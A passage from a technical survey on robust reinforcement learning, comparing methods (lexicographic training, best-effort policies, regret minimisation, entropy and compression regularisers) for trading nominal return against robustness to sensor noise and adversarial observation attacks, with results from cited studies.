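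Xu and Mannor's example is a machine that costs more to run as it wears out, by an uncertain amount, until the owner replaces it. Across the frontier, full protection raises the nominal cost by 12%, from 16.79 to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%, from 29.28 to 25.68. They also drew the running costs at random 300 times for each policy. The policies weighted towards nominal cost had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that penalise large costs heavily.

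### Why the best compromise may need memory

Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem much harder, because they change which states the agent visits. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, the agent first goes left or right with equal probability. The right path always leads to a junction. The left path leads to a reward of 10 in the nominal model, but to the same junction in the worst case. At the junction, the agent can take a safe action worth 5, or a risky one worth 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

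| Choice at the junction | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Safe after the left-hand path, risky after the right-hand path | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

If the agent arrives from the left, the nominal model has already failed. Playing safe in that case doesn't lower nominal performance, because the agent never arrives from the left under the nominal model. A memoryless policy can't take into account which direction the agent came from, and mixing the two actions at random never raises its sum above 13.

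Noisy observations create the same difficulty. A false reading changes the agent's action and therefore the states it visits next, so the nominal and worst-case returns average over different states. A weighted sum of the two returns is easy to write down for a noisy sensor, but the linear programme no longer solves it.

### Nominal return first, robustness second

A weight also makes the loss hard to control. In the two-state task, raising w from 0.69 to 0.71 cuts the nominal loss of the best choice from 6 to zero, because the policy jumps from one end of the frontier to the other. A cap on the nominal loss works better in this task. With a cap of 1.5, the best choice is q = 0.75, which has a nominal return of 8.5 and a worst-case return of −6.5.

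In *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024) train policies with a cap of this kind. They look for the policy with the smallest robustness gap among those whose nominal loss is at most ε. "Lexicographic" means that the objectives have a strict order of priority. The training method comes from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), who developed algorithms that maximise one reward signal and then a second without giving up the first.

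The gap depends on the noise kernel T, and the method has to work when T is unknown. Jarne Ornia and colleagues get around this with an inclusion theorem. For any kernel T,

$$\bar\Pi\;\subseteq\;\Pi_T\;\subseteq\;\Pi_D\;\subseteq\;\Pi_0$$

- Π̄ contains the constant policies, which act the same way on every reading.
- Π_T contains the fixed points of the noise, the policies with π_T = π. If a sensor confuses A with B and C with D but never mixes the pairs, a policy can take one action on A and B and another on C and D.
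- Π_D contains the policies with zero noise disadvantage in every state they visit. Noise may change their actions, but only to actions that are equally good on average.
- Π₀ contains the maximally robust policies, whose gap is zero. In some of them, noise does harm in one state and an equal amount of good in another.

Mixing two constant policies gives another constant policy, and the same holds for fixed points, so Π̄ and Π_T are convex. The two larger sets are not necessarily convex, which makes them harder to target in training.

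Constant policies are fixed points of every kernel. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore train with an artificial kernel T̃ whose only fixed points are the constant policies. Uniform or Gaussian noise added to the observation has this property. Any step towards the fixed points of T̃ is then also a step towards fixed points of the real noise, whatever it is. The second objective penalises the difference between the policy and its blurred copy:

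$$K(\pi)=\frac12\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\tilde T}(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

Here μ_π(s) is how often the policy visits s. The expression is another sensitivity penalty, and without the cap it would produce a controller that ignores its sensors.

### The two-timescale update

Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ and a multiplier λ together:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+(\beta_1+\lambda\beta_2)\nabla J(\theta)-\beta_2\,g(\theta),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J-\varepsilon-J(\theta))\big)$$

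Ĵ is an estimate of the best nominal return, and the learning rates β₁, β₂ and η make the policy respond faster to the return than to the penalty. If the return falls below Ĵ − ε, λ rises and gives the return more weight relative to the penalty. This update minimises sensitivity subject to a limit on the nominal loss, whereas constrained training with a learned multiplier, such as RaC, maximises nominal return subject to a limit on the gap.

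To compute g, the algorithm draws a disturbed reading y from T̃ for each visited state s and pushes the policy's action probabilities at s towards those at y. This takes little computation and needs no adversary, although g is not the exact gradient of K.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that θ almost surely converges to a policy that minimises K among those within ε of the best return. They assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, that learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and that the underlying algorithm, such as PPO, converges when it trains on the return alone. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum, ε limits the loss relative to that optimum, so the nominal loss can exceed ε by the amount that training on the return alone would also have lost.

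The proof is also less general than the theorem. It covers convergence of the sensitivity step only for policies stored as a table, not for neural networks. It also assumes that a weighted sum of two objectives has no false optima if neither objective has any. This is not always true, because two functions that each have one peak, in different places, can have a sum with two peaks of different heights, and the lower one is a false optimum. The cap on nominal loss is therefore a sound design goal, but an engineer who trains a neural network still has to measure whether training met it.

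### What the cap achieved

The experiments use the MiniGrid worlds in which ordinary PPO was so fragile. Jarne Ornia and colleagues set the tolerance to keep the return as close as possible to the best, apparently within 1%. They trained ten agents per method and reported the median agent. Each entry below gives the return on clean observations, then under uniform noise, Gaussian noise and an adversary.

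| Task | PPO | Lexicographic, uniform T̃ | Lexicographic, Gaussian T̃ | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 0.95 / 0.80 / 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.71 | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.95 / 0.21 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 0.93 / 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.84 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.89 / 0.92 / 0.38 | 0.88 / 0.64 / 0.85 / 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.91 / 0.23 / 0.50 / −0.49 | 0.91 / 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.61 / 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.91 / 0.45 / 0.68 / 0.55 |

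The lexicographic policies lose at most 0.02 of nominal return, which is within the spread between runs, and have the highest returns under noise. The fairest test of unknown noise is to use different noise in training and testing. Policies trained with Gaussian noise beat PPO and SA-PPO under uniform noise in all three tasks. SA-PPO does best against the adversary every time, which is consistent with its training on worst-case observations.

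The results with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, are weaker. In DynamicObstacles, training with uniform T̃ lowered the clean return from 0.91 to 0.88 and raised the return under uniform noise only from 0.27 to 0.43. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried penalising the noise disadvantage itself, which lets the policy change its actions as long as the value stays the same. That variant kept the clean return at 0.91 and reached 0.56 under uniform noise. However, it did no better than the ordinary penalty in LavaGap, and it has not been proven to converge.

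*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (2025) presents a later algorithm with a proven limit on how far its performance falls short of the best strategy for ranked objectives. The algorithm handles several rewards, so this limit alone doesn't guarantee performance under sensor noise. Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect that methods with a model of the system could outperform theirs because they can filter the noise.

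### Best-effort policies

A robust policy can also lose nominal return without improving its worst-case return. Several policies may share the best worst-case return, and a standard algorithm picks one of them arbitrarily. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule for choosing among them. One policy dominates another if its return is at least as high under every transition kernel in the uncertainty set and higher under at least one. A best-effort policy is one that no other policy dominates.

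In a two-state example, the agent earns 1 per step in the second state and nothing in the first. The first action moves it from the first state to the second with probability ξ, and the second action does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, the agent never leaves the first state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. But for every other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.5, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second action gives a discounted return of 6.2 from the first state, compared with 4.5 for the first action.

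Abate and colleagues prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort. Their algorithm first finds all policies with the best worst-case return. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable kernel. If a tie remains, it compares how fast the policies' values change as the kernel moves between the worst and the most favourable case.

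Abate and colleagues tested the tie-break on grid worlds where, for every direction, the agent could choose between an action with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance of slipping was uncertain but never higher. PRISM, a standard program for analysing MDPs, chose the better action in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on which action came first in the input file. With the tie-break, the figure was 100%. The second run of the algorithm less than doubled the computing time. They report no nominal returns, so the size of the benefit in an ordinary task is unknown.

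A best-effort policy may not be the best on the nominal model, because two undominated policies can each have the higher return under different kernels. An engineer who wants nominal return can instead use it to break ties among the policies with the best worst-case return. If this leaves a single policy, that policy is also best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would have tied with it both in the worst case and on the nominal model.

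The tie-break recovers only the loss from choosing arbitrarily among policies tied for the best worst-case return. In the one-step task, the safe action is the only policy with the best worst-case return, so there is no tie to break and the nominal loss of 6 remains. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case. This would resemble the lexicographic rule, but it would cap the loss in worst-case return instead of the loss in nominal return.

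### Minimising regret

Sensitivity penalties are meant to stop false readings from changing the agent's actions. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) argue that some attacks will succeed anyway, so training should reduce the harm they do. On a simulated highway, a small set of attacks changed a RADIAL policy's action only 5% of the time but lowered its score from about 22 to 4.2. One of their own policies still scored 20.1, even though attacks changed its action 60% of the time. Their policies learn, for example, to stay far enough from other vehicles to allow for an error in the distance sensor.

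Regret usually means the shortfall from the best possible decision. Belaire and colleagues use it for the difference between a policy's value without an adversary and the same policy's value with one, which is essentially the robustness gap. Minimising the largest such difference is hard, because it requires a search over adversaries and breaks the step-by-step structure that the Bellman equations rely on. They replace it with a sum of immediate differences in reward:

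$$C^{\pi}(y)=R(y,\pi(y))-\min_{s\in B(y)}R(s,\pi(y))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^{\pi}(y')\big]$$

For each reading y, the agent compares the reward it expects with the reward its action would earn in the worst nearby true state. The difference satisfies a Bellman-type equation, so an algorithm can learn it like an ordinary value function and minimise it without exposing the agent to attacks in training.

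Minimising C alone, however, can favour the wrong action. In the lane example, where an adversary can report either side, steering correctly for the reported side earns 1 if the reading is true and 0 if it is false, a difference of 1. Steering the wrong way earns 0 if the reading is true, and no nearby state gives a lower reward, so the difference is 0. Minimising C therefore produces a vehicle that always steers away from the centre.

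Belaire and colleagues recognise that minimising regret can make a policy too cautious. In their version for Q-networks, a final round of training maximises V − βC, and the agent may choose only between the action with the highest value and the action with the least regret. The weight β sets the compromise, as w does for the frontier, but the method does not guarantee a limit on the nominal loss.

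On clean observations, their PPO version, RAD-PPO, scored 3,473 in Hopper (ordinary PPO scored 2,741), 4,743 in Walker2d (3,635) and 4,426 in HalfCheetah (5,566). The method therefore seemed to gain nominal return on two robots and lose 20% on the third. But the gains came from a weak baseline, since ordinary PPO reached 4,128 in Hopper and 5,002 in Walker2d in a later study by two of the same researchers. RAD-PPO's scores are 16% and 5% lower than those.

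Random noise reduced RAD-PPO's return by less than 2% in Hopper and HalfCheetah, to 3,415 and 4,387 respectively. A policy trained against a learned adversary had a much higher clean return in HalfCheetah, 6,289, but random noise reduced it to 3,414. Training against that adversary had evidently not prepared the policy for a different kind of disturbance.

### Adversarial counterfactual error

The later study, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, replaces the worst nearby state with a weighted average over possible true states. After receiving an observation y, the agent forms a belief about the true state and compares the reward it would earn if y were the true state with the average reward under that belief. A state gets more weight if an adversary in that state would have had good reason to show y.

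The variant A3B scores a candidate state s by dividing the change that y would cause in the policy's action distribution by the largest change that an attack from s could cause. A low score makes s less likely, because if s were the true state, the adversary would probably have shown a far more disruptive reading. The belief is proportional to the exponential of the score. When the strongest attack is known, scores lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never considers one candidate more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another. This keeps the belief fairly even and makes A3B much less pessimistic than a minimum.

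Training maximises the ordinary advantage minus λ times the accumulated error δ. For an exact belief, δ approximates the difference between the value without an attack, V, and the value under attack, U:

$$|V-U-\delta|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma K\,\Xi}{1-\gamma}$$

K is the highest value of any state, and Ξ is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of the next reading with and without the attack. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so K can be as high as 100 when γ = 0.99, which makes the right-hand side 9,900Ξ. Since V and U can differ by at most 100, the bound is useful only if Ξ is below about 0.01, but an attack that shifts every reading can push Ξ close to 1. The practical algorithm also bases its belief on the latest reading alone, which the theorem doesn't cover.

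The measured returns are much better than this bound suggests. The table gives the clean return followed by the lowest return across three kinds of attack. RAD is the earlier regret method.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,128 / 128 | 5,002 / 427 | 5,794 / −388 | 5,620 / −121 |
| WocaR | 3,136 / 1,510 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,220 / 3,475 | 5,421 / 2,779 |
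| RAD | 3,473 / 2,403 | 4,743 / 3,864 | 4,426 / 4,022 | 4,780 / 2,756 |
| A3B | 3,766 / 2,580 | 5,341 / 4,931 | 5,538 / 4,478 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

A3B loses 9% of PPO's nominal return in Hopper, 4% in HalfCheetah and 1% in Ant, and gains 7% in Walker2d. It has higher nominal and worst-case returns than RAD on every robot, so RAD's robustness did not require its larger nominal loss. The true worst-case returns may be lower than the table suggests, because the learned attacker, trained for 500 episodes, does not seem to have been the strongest possible. On HalfCheetah, it did less damage to WocaR and RAD than simpler attacks did.

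One method compared in the study, Protected, chooses the balance between nominal performance and robustness after deployment. It trains a set of policies, none of which is better than another in all circumstances, and shifts between them over 800 complete runs based on their returns. On clean observations in HalfCheetah, it scored 7,095 with this adaptation and 4,777 without it. Much of the nominal loss can therefore come from having to choose one policy before knowing how severe the disturbance will be. But this adaptation is unsuitable for a vehicle that may crash during hundreds of trial runs.

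### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A policy learns little from an attack that makes its task impossible. BARPO deals with strong attacks by giving the adversary a less damaging goal. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* instead adjusts the attack's strength to the situation. If an agent has to cross a narrow bridge, for example, the attack must be weak there, but it can be strong on open ground, where a mistake does little harm.

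An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving if an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

Q* is the best value the agent can achieve without an attack, and Q^worst is the best it can achieve against the strongest attack. The parameter α restricts which attacks are allowed, and α = 0 allows all of them. If Q* is 10, Q^worst is 0 and α is 0.3, an attack is allowed only if the agent can still achieve a value of at least 3. In large tasks, a network estimates the return for each attack strength, and training uses these estimates to choose one.

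When the strongest attack would destroy all reward everywhere, the worst α-preserving attack preserves the ranking of actions, so a nominally optimal policy remains optimal. For weaker attacks, the agent's preferences can change. Leaving aside a correction term, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case value exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in nominal value. Suppose a fast route is worth 10 nominally and 2 in the worst case, and a safe route is worth 8 and 5. The safe route gains 3 in the worst case and loses 2 nominally, so the agent prefers it when α is below 0.6. Xu and Mannor's weighted sum with w = α gives the same answer.

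The guarantee applies to the reward an adapted agent could get, which may be more than the current policy gets. For example, if a sensor always reports the wrong side of the lane, all the reward counts as preserved because a controller that knows about the error can do the opposite, even though a controller that trusts the sensor gets none. The interpolated values also may not correspond to any real MDP, so the exact method for small problems has weaker guarantees than ordinary robust value iteration.

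In a grid world with attacks on the dynamics, ordinary robust value iteration produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the version with α = 0.3 produced one that reached the goal. In deep reinforcement learning experiments, training with intermediate values of α preserved nominal performance and gave better robustness across a range of attack strengths than training with a fixed or randomly chosen attack strength.

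### How much error can a finished policy tolerate?

All these methods fix the disturbance and look for a policy. The policy observation robustness problem, posed in 2026, reverses this. The policy π is given, and the engineer wants to know how large the observation error can become before the return drops below a threshold v:

$$\varepsilon_{\max}(\pi)=\max\{\varepsilon : J_{B_\varepsilon}(\pi)\ge v\}$$

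Here B_ε(s) contains every reading within ε of the true state. A larger ε only adds to the adversary's options, so the worst-case return never rises with ε. In a small environment, a program can therefore approximate the limit by bisection, using Zhang and colleagues' Bellman operator to compute the worst-case return for each trial value of ε. The policy stays fixed, so this avoids the difficulties of finding an optimal policy.

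The answer depends on how the engineer sets the threshold. In the one-step task, let p be the probability that the sensor swaps the readings, for p up to 0.5:

| Policy | Nominal return | Largest p that keeps the return at 7 | Largest p that keeps 90% of the policy's own nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the sensor (q = 1) | 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| q = 0.75 | 8.5 | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| q = 0.5 | 7 | 0 | 0.07 |
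| Safe action (q = 0) | 4 | Never reaches 7 | Any |

With a fixed threshold, the policy that relies on its sensor tolerates the most noise because it can lose the most return before it fails. With a relative threshold, the order reverses, and the policy that ignores its sensor looks best again. A specification for a real controller should therefore state the threshold as a required level of performance.

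Nobody can compute a large neural network's worst-case return exactly, but tests can narrow down its tolerance. If an attack of size ε pushes the score below the required score, the tolerance is below ε. For example, the attack of 3/255 per pixel cut CAR-DQN's RoadRunner score to 28,588, so its tolerance is below 3/255 if the required score is 40,000. Certified bounds on the network's output can prove that the tolerance is at least some smaller value.

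## Does rewarding random or compressible behaviour give robustness more cheaply?

Most of the methods covered so far build the disturbance into training, as a perturbation set, a noise kernel or an adversary. Some regularisers don't model the sensor. They reward the agent for acting randomly, visiting many different states or moving in a regular pattern, and any protection against noise is a side effect. If they worked, they would be a simpler way to get robustness, because they need no attacker and no estimate of the sensor's errors.

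### Rewarding randomness

The entropy of a policy measures how unpredictable its actions are:

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The policy's entropy in state s is zero if it always takes the same action there, and highest if all actions are equally likely. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the basis of SAC, adds this entropy to the reward at every step, multiplied by a weight α called the temperature, mainly to keep the agent exploring.

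Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, consider a one-step choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With an entropy weight of α = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. Suppose an adversary may replace the rewards r with r̃, as long as the average of exp(r − r̃) over the two actions is at most 1. It can then lower one reward only by raising the other.

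| Policy | Nominal return | Return under the worst rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2 | 1.31 |
| Better action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The middle policy has the best guarantee but gives up 0.27 of nominal return. The adversary's best move against it is to set both rewards to 1.62.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove more generally that, for any concave regulariser, the policy that maximises the regularised objective is also optimal for the worst reward function when the adversary is penalised for changing the rewards. With SAC's entropy bonus and α = 1, the penalty is 1.72 for lowering every reward by 1 and 6.39 for lowering every reward by 2. The adversary therefore never gains from a uniform cut and has to target the actions that the policy favours.

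Husain and colleagues show that the worst reward function has the form V(s) − γ𝔼[V(s′)], which makes all actions in a state equally good, like the two rewards of 1.62. Every policy is optimal for such a reward function, so this optimality does not distinguish the regularised policy from any other. The useful part of the result is that the regularised policy makes the guaranteed return as high as possible.

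### Why the theorem does not cover sensors

The adversary in these theorems changes the rewards, whereas a faulty sensor changes the actions. For the vehicle whose sensor reports the wrong side of the lane 20% of the time, an entropy bonus with α = 1 leads it to steer correctly for the reported side 73% of the time. Its nominal return falls from 10 to 7.3 and its noisy return from 8 to 6.4, while its worst-case return rises from 0 to 2.7. Choosing some actions by coin toss has the same effect. If the engineer switches off the randomness after training, as is done in most tests, the vehicle always follows its sensor and the three returns go back to 10, 8 and 0.

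For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on the return. It requires training on a more pessimistic reward, roughly the logarithm of the original plus a bonus for unpredictable transitions. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that this result might extend to noisy observations, since a POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if the state is the agent's belief. The policy would then have to act on that belief, whereas the policies they tested act on the current observation.

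In multi-step tasks, an entropy bonus can also change the policy's most likely action, because it favours states with many acceptable actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) tests this on a simulated pendulum and on Hopper. The agents trained without noise at various temperatures and were then tested with random noise added to their most likely actions. Higher temperatures lowered the return but made the agents better at staying within the task's constraints. Sensor errors also cause harm by changing the agent's actions, so some of this protection may carry over to them, with a similar loss of nominal return.

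### When the bonus misleads

The nominal loss can be large. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and all others lead to a bad one. In the good state, the agent chooses another number and earns 1 if it is within 0.1 of zero, but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, the agent loses 1 whatever it chooses.

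The best plan earns a return of 1. But with an entropy weight of α = 1, the value including entropy is lower in the good state (about −0.6), where only a tenth of the actions are safe, than in the bad state (about −0.3), where the agent can act at random without further loss. SAC converged to the bad state, while PPO reached the good one.

Noise can make SAC's choice correct. If the second action misses the safe range with probability p, the good state is worth 1 − 21p, which is below −1 once p exceeds about 9.5%. But the bonus steers the agent away from states where precision matters even when precision is easy.

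Zhang, Chang and Gao prove that adding such traps to any MDP with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, while the return of the true optimal policy stays the same. In their experiments, SAC did worse than PPO at controlling a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks, including Hopper. Because the two algorithms differ in more than entropy, Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of SAC that omits the entropy bonus wherever it strongly distorts the action values. This version controlled the vehicle and the quadrotor better than ordinary SAC.

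### Rewarding visits to many states

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus for the entropy of the states the agent visits. If two routes to a goal are equally good, this bonus rewards the agent for using both, whereas a bonus for random actions may only make it wobble along one.

Using this bonus is also exactly equivalent to optimising for an uncertain reward chosen by an adversary. At low temperatures, the adversary can lower the expected reward in each state by at most ε. At high temperatures, this limit applies only to the average reduction across all states, so the adversary can lower the reward by more than ε in some of them. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, it could lower the expected reward in a single state by 10.

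For changed dynamics, they again prove only a lower bound, and adding a policy-entropy bonus at the same temperature loosens that bound. They also prove that no regulariser that depends only on the policy and the transition probabilities can equal the loss from worst-case transitions, unless it is always zero. If all rewards are the same, changing the transitions doesn't change the return, so the regulariser would have to be zero for every policy. The same argument applies to sensors, because misreading the state wouldn't change the return either. An entropy bonus therefore can't measure the robustness gap exactly. In a task with random outcomes, rewarding either kind of entropy can also lower the average return over the worst outcomes by any amount, because it doesn't favour predictable returns.

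In the experiments, Ashlag and colleagues chose the largest bonuses that lowered nominal performance by less than 5%. The agents with a state-entropy bonus, which also received some policy entropy to stabilise training, coped best when a large wall blocked the usual route or the goal moved. Policy entropy alone did slightly better when small obstacles were scattered over the grid.

These tests did not include noisy observations. A second route helps when a wall blocks the first, but a faulty sensor affects the agent on every route. The benefit also depended on how many trial runs the algorithm used to estimate state entropy. With only four, the advantage over policy entropy became uncertain while nominal performance hardly changed, so only testing under disturbance would reveal the difference.

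### Two chaotic systems with noisy sensors

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues directly tested whether the policy-entropy bonus gives robustness to sensor noise. They used two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly: the Lorenz system, three equations from a model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, among other things.

They trained ten PPO controllers at each of five levels of entropy bonus, including zero, on exact observations. Training lasted 1 million steps for Lorenz and 2 million for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. The bonus shrank steadily and reached zero after a quarter of the training, so all the controllers had the same objective for the remaining three quarters. Any lasting difference in robustness therefore comes from the bonus's effect early in training.

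They then added Gaussian noise of three strengths to the observations and measured the relative increase in cost. For Lorenz, this increase tended to shrink as the entropy level rose, up to and including the highest level. For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, it shrank up to an intermediate entropy level and then grew again, particularly at the highest level.

Two properties of the trained networks followed the same pattern. The first is the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm limits how much it can stretch the difference between two inputs, so the product limits how far a sensor error can move the average action. If two layers have norms of 3 and 2, an error of 0.1 can move the average action by at most 0.6. For Lorenz, the product tended to fall as entropy rose, while for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky it fell and then rose again. This suggests that the early bonus led training towards smoother controllers,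 much as a sensitivity penalty would.

The second property is the trace of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the action distribution responds to small changes in the network's weights. For a Gaussian policy with average action μ and a fixed variance σᵢ² for each action dimension i, it equals

$$\operatorname{Tr}\,\mathcal I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\,\mu_i(s)\|^2}{\sigma_i^2}\Big]$$

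Less robust controllers tended to have more states where the trace was very large. But the trace has the action variance in its denominator, so a controller that acts more randomly has a lower trace even if its average action is no smoother. This makes the trace weaker evidence of smoothness than the norms. Both results are correlations, and testing whether the norms affect robustness would require changing them directly.

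The study reports only the relative increase in cost under noise, not the clean costs, so it doesn't show whether the robust controllers gave up nominal performance or whether they had lower costs under noise. For example, if the bonus reduced the relative increase from 50% to 30%, the cost under noise would fall only if the clean cost rose by less than about 15% (1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15).

### Rewarding predictable sequences

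Walking and running are repetitive, so a good controller's actions should be partly predictable from its earlier ones. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, turned this into a regulariser. A second network φ predicts each action from the preceding ones, and the agent trains on the reward

$$\tilde R_t=R_t-\alpha\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\varphi(a_t\mid a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_{t-1})\big]$$

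If the policy gives an action a probability of 0.9 and the predictor gives it 0.5, the term in brackets is log 1.8, or 0.59. The term averages zero only if the observation adds nothing to what the past actions predict. The penalty alone would therefore favour a controller that ignores its sensors, such as a fixed oscillator, and only the task reward favours using them.

This version is called SPAC. Another version, LZ-SAC, replaces the predictor with LZ4, a standard file compressor, and penalises each action for the length it adds to the compressed record.

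On clean observations, LZ-SAC matched or beat SAC on most of eight simulated tasks, while SPAC reached about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopping, running and walking robots. Under Gaussian sensor noise, LZ-SAC fell to 28% of its clean return and SAC to 30%. SPAC and MIRACLE, an earlier method that makes single actions predictable, lost a smaller share of their clean returns. LZ-SAC still had the highest return at every noise level because its clean return was higher.

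Saanum and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to robustness from the compressor. But LZ-SAC kept a slightly smaller percentage of its return than SAC did, which doesn't support that explanation for its lead over SAC.

### Trajectory entropy and total correlation

Two later methods also add a predictability term to SAC. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) introduces TERL, which penalises the entropy of the whole action sequence given the sequence of internal representations. In practice, a network predicts each action from the previous action and the representations before and after it, and the agent receives a bonus when the prediction is good.

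Taken literally, this entropy does not measure simplicity. If a policy chooses its action deterministically from the representation, the action has no uncertainty given the representation, however erratic the behaviour. Any pressure towards regular movement must come from the predictor's limited ability to learn erratic patterns.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MTC, which rewards total correlation, the amount of information saved by encoding a whole trajectory together instead of each step separately. If two fair coin tosses always match, their total correlation is log 2, about 0.69. Total correlation is zero for independent tosses, and also for a constant sequence, because there is nothing to save.

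The exact quantity would therefore not reward a controller for always doing the same thing, but the lower bound that MTC can compute does. This bound compares the policy and the encoder with predictions from the history. Its maximum is zero, which a controller reaches if its representation and actions ignore the state. In the main experiments, the bound's action term has a weight of only one millionth, so the regulariser acts almost entirely on the encoder.

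### Better learning or less sensitivity?

You, Wang and Liu trained 20 agents per method on six walking, running and standing tasks, then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observations. The clean column in the table is each method's score without noise divided by the best method's score on that task, averaged over the tasks. The noisy columns are that average multiplied by the share of return the method kept under noise. RPC is an earlier method that limits the information in the representation.

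| Method | Clean | Share kept, σ = 0.04 | Noisy, σ = 0.04 | Share kept, σ = 0.10 | Noisy, σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERL | 1.00 | 92.9% | 0.93 | 78.8% | 0.79 |
| SAC | 0.80 | 90.7% | 0.72 | 77.7% | 0.62 |
| RPC | 0.62 | 91.9% | 0.57 | 79.9% | 0.50 |
| LZ-SAC | 0.54 | 83.9% | 0.45 | 73.1% | 0.39 |

TERL improves on SAC both with and without noise, so it doesn't just trade nominal return for noisy return. But it has nearly all of its lead even on clean observations, and at σ = 0.10 its absolute robustness gap is 0.21, compared with 0.18 for SAC. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from better control rather than lower sensitivity to noise.

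It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. The penalty's weight was 0.0001 on one task and 0.00001 on the others. On the walking task, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 made the recorded movements only 2% more compressible, while a weight of 0.01 halved their compressed size. TERL also trains an encoder together with the policy, which may explain some of the gain.

LZ-SAC scored below SAC on all six tasks here, the reverse of the 2023 result. The 2023 study used different training settings, and its SAC baseline may have been weak. You, Liu and colleagues report the same SAC scores on the tasks the two 2025 studies share, and they note that these scores are stronger than earlier published ones. Some of the advantage of compression in 2023 may therefore have come from the baseline.

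MTC also had a higher clean return than SAC on seven of eight tasks, and the highest average return under noise. Its largest gains were on Hopper Stand (933 compared with 683) and Quadruped Walk (944 compared with 738), where SAC's results had an uncertainty of about ±100 points. On Cheetah Run, MTC scored 874 without noise and SAC scored 811, but the two did about equally well under sensor noise.

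The best evidence that MTC reduces sensitivity comes from Walker Stand, where a two-legged robot has to stay upright. MTC and SAC had almost identical clean scores, 983 and 985, but MTC did better under sensor noise. Strengthening the regulariser improved MTC's noisy return further without lowering its clean return. MTC showed no measurable trade-off on this task, perhaps because standing still requires little reaction to small changes in the readings.

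None of the three compression studies compares its method with a sensitivity penalty or with ordinary training on noisy observations, and none tests it against an adversary. They show that compression can improve on SAC, but not that it handles a noisy sensor with less loss of nominal performance than adding similar noise during training.

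## Does regularising the representation avoid the trade-off?

MTC regularises almost only the encoder, the part of the policy network that turns an observation into an internal vector called the representation. Many other methods also regularise the encoder and leave the rest of the network free to react as sharply as the task requires. The aim is to remove whatever doesn't matter for control before it can affect the actions. This can avoid the trade-off when a disturbance changes only irrelevant parts of the observation, such as the background of a camera image, but not when it makes one state look like another that needs a different action.

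### Limiting how far noise moves the representation

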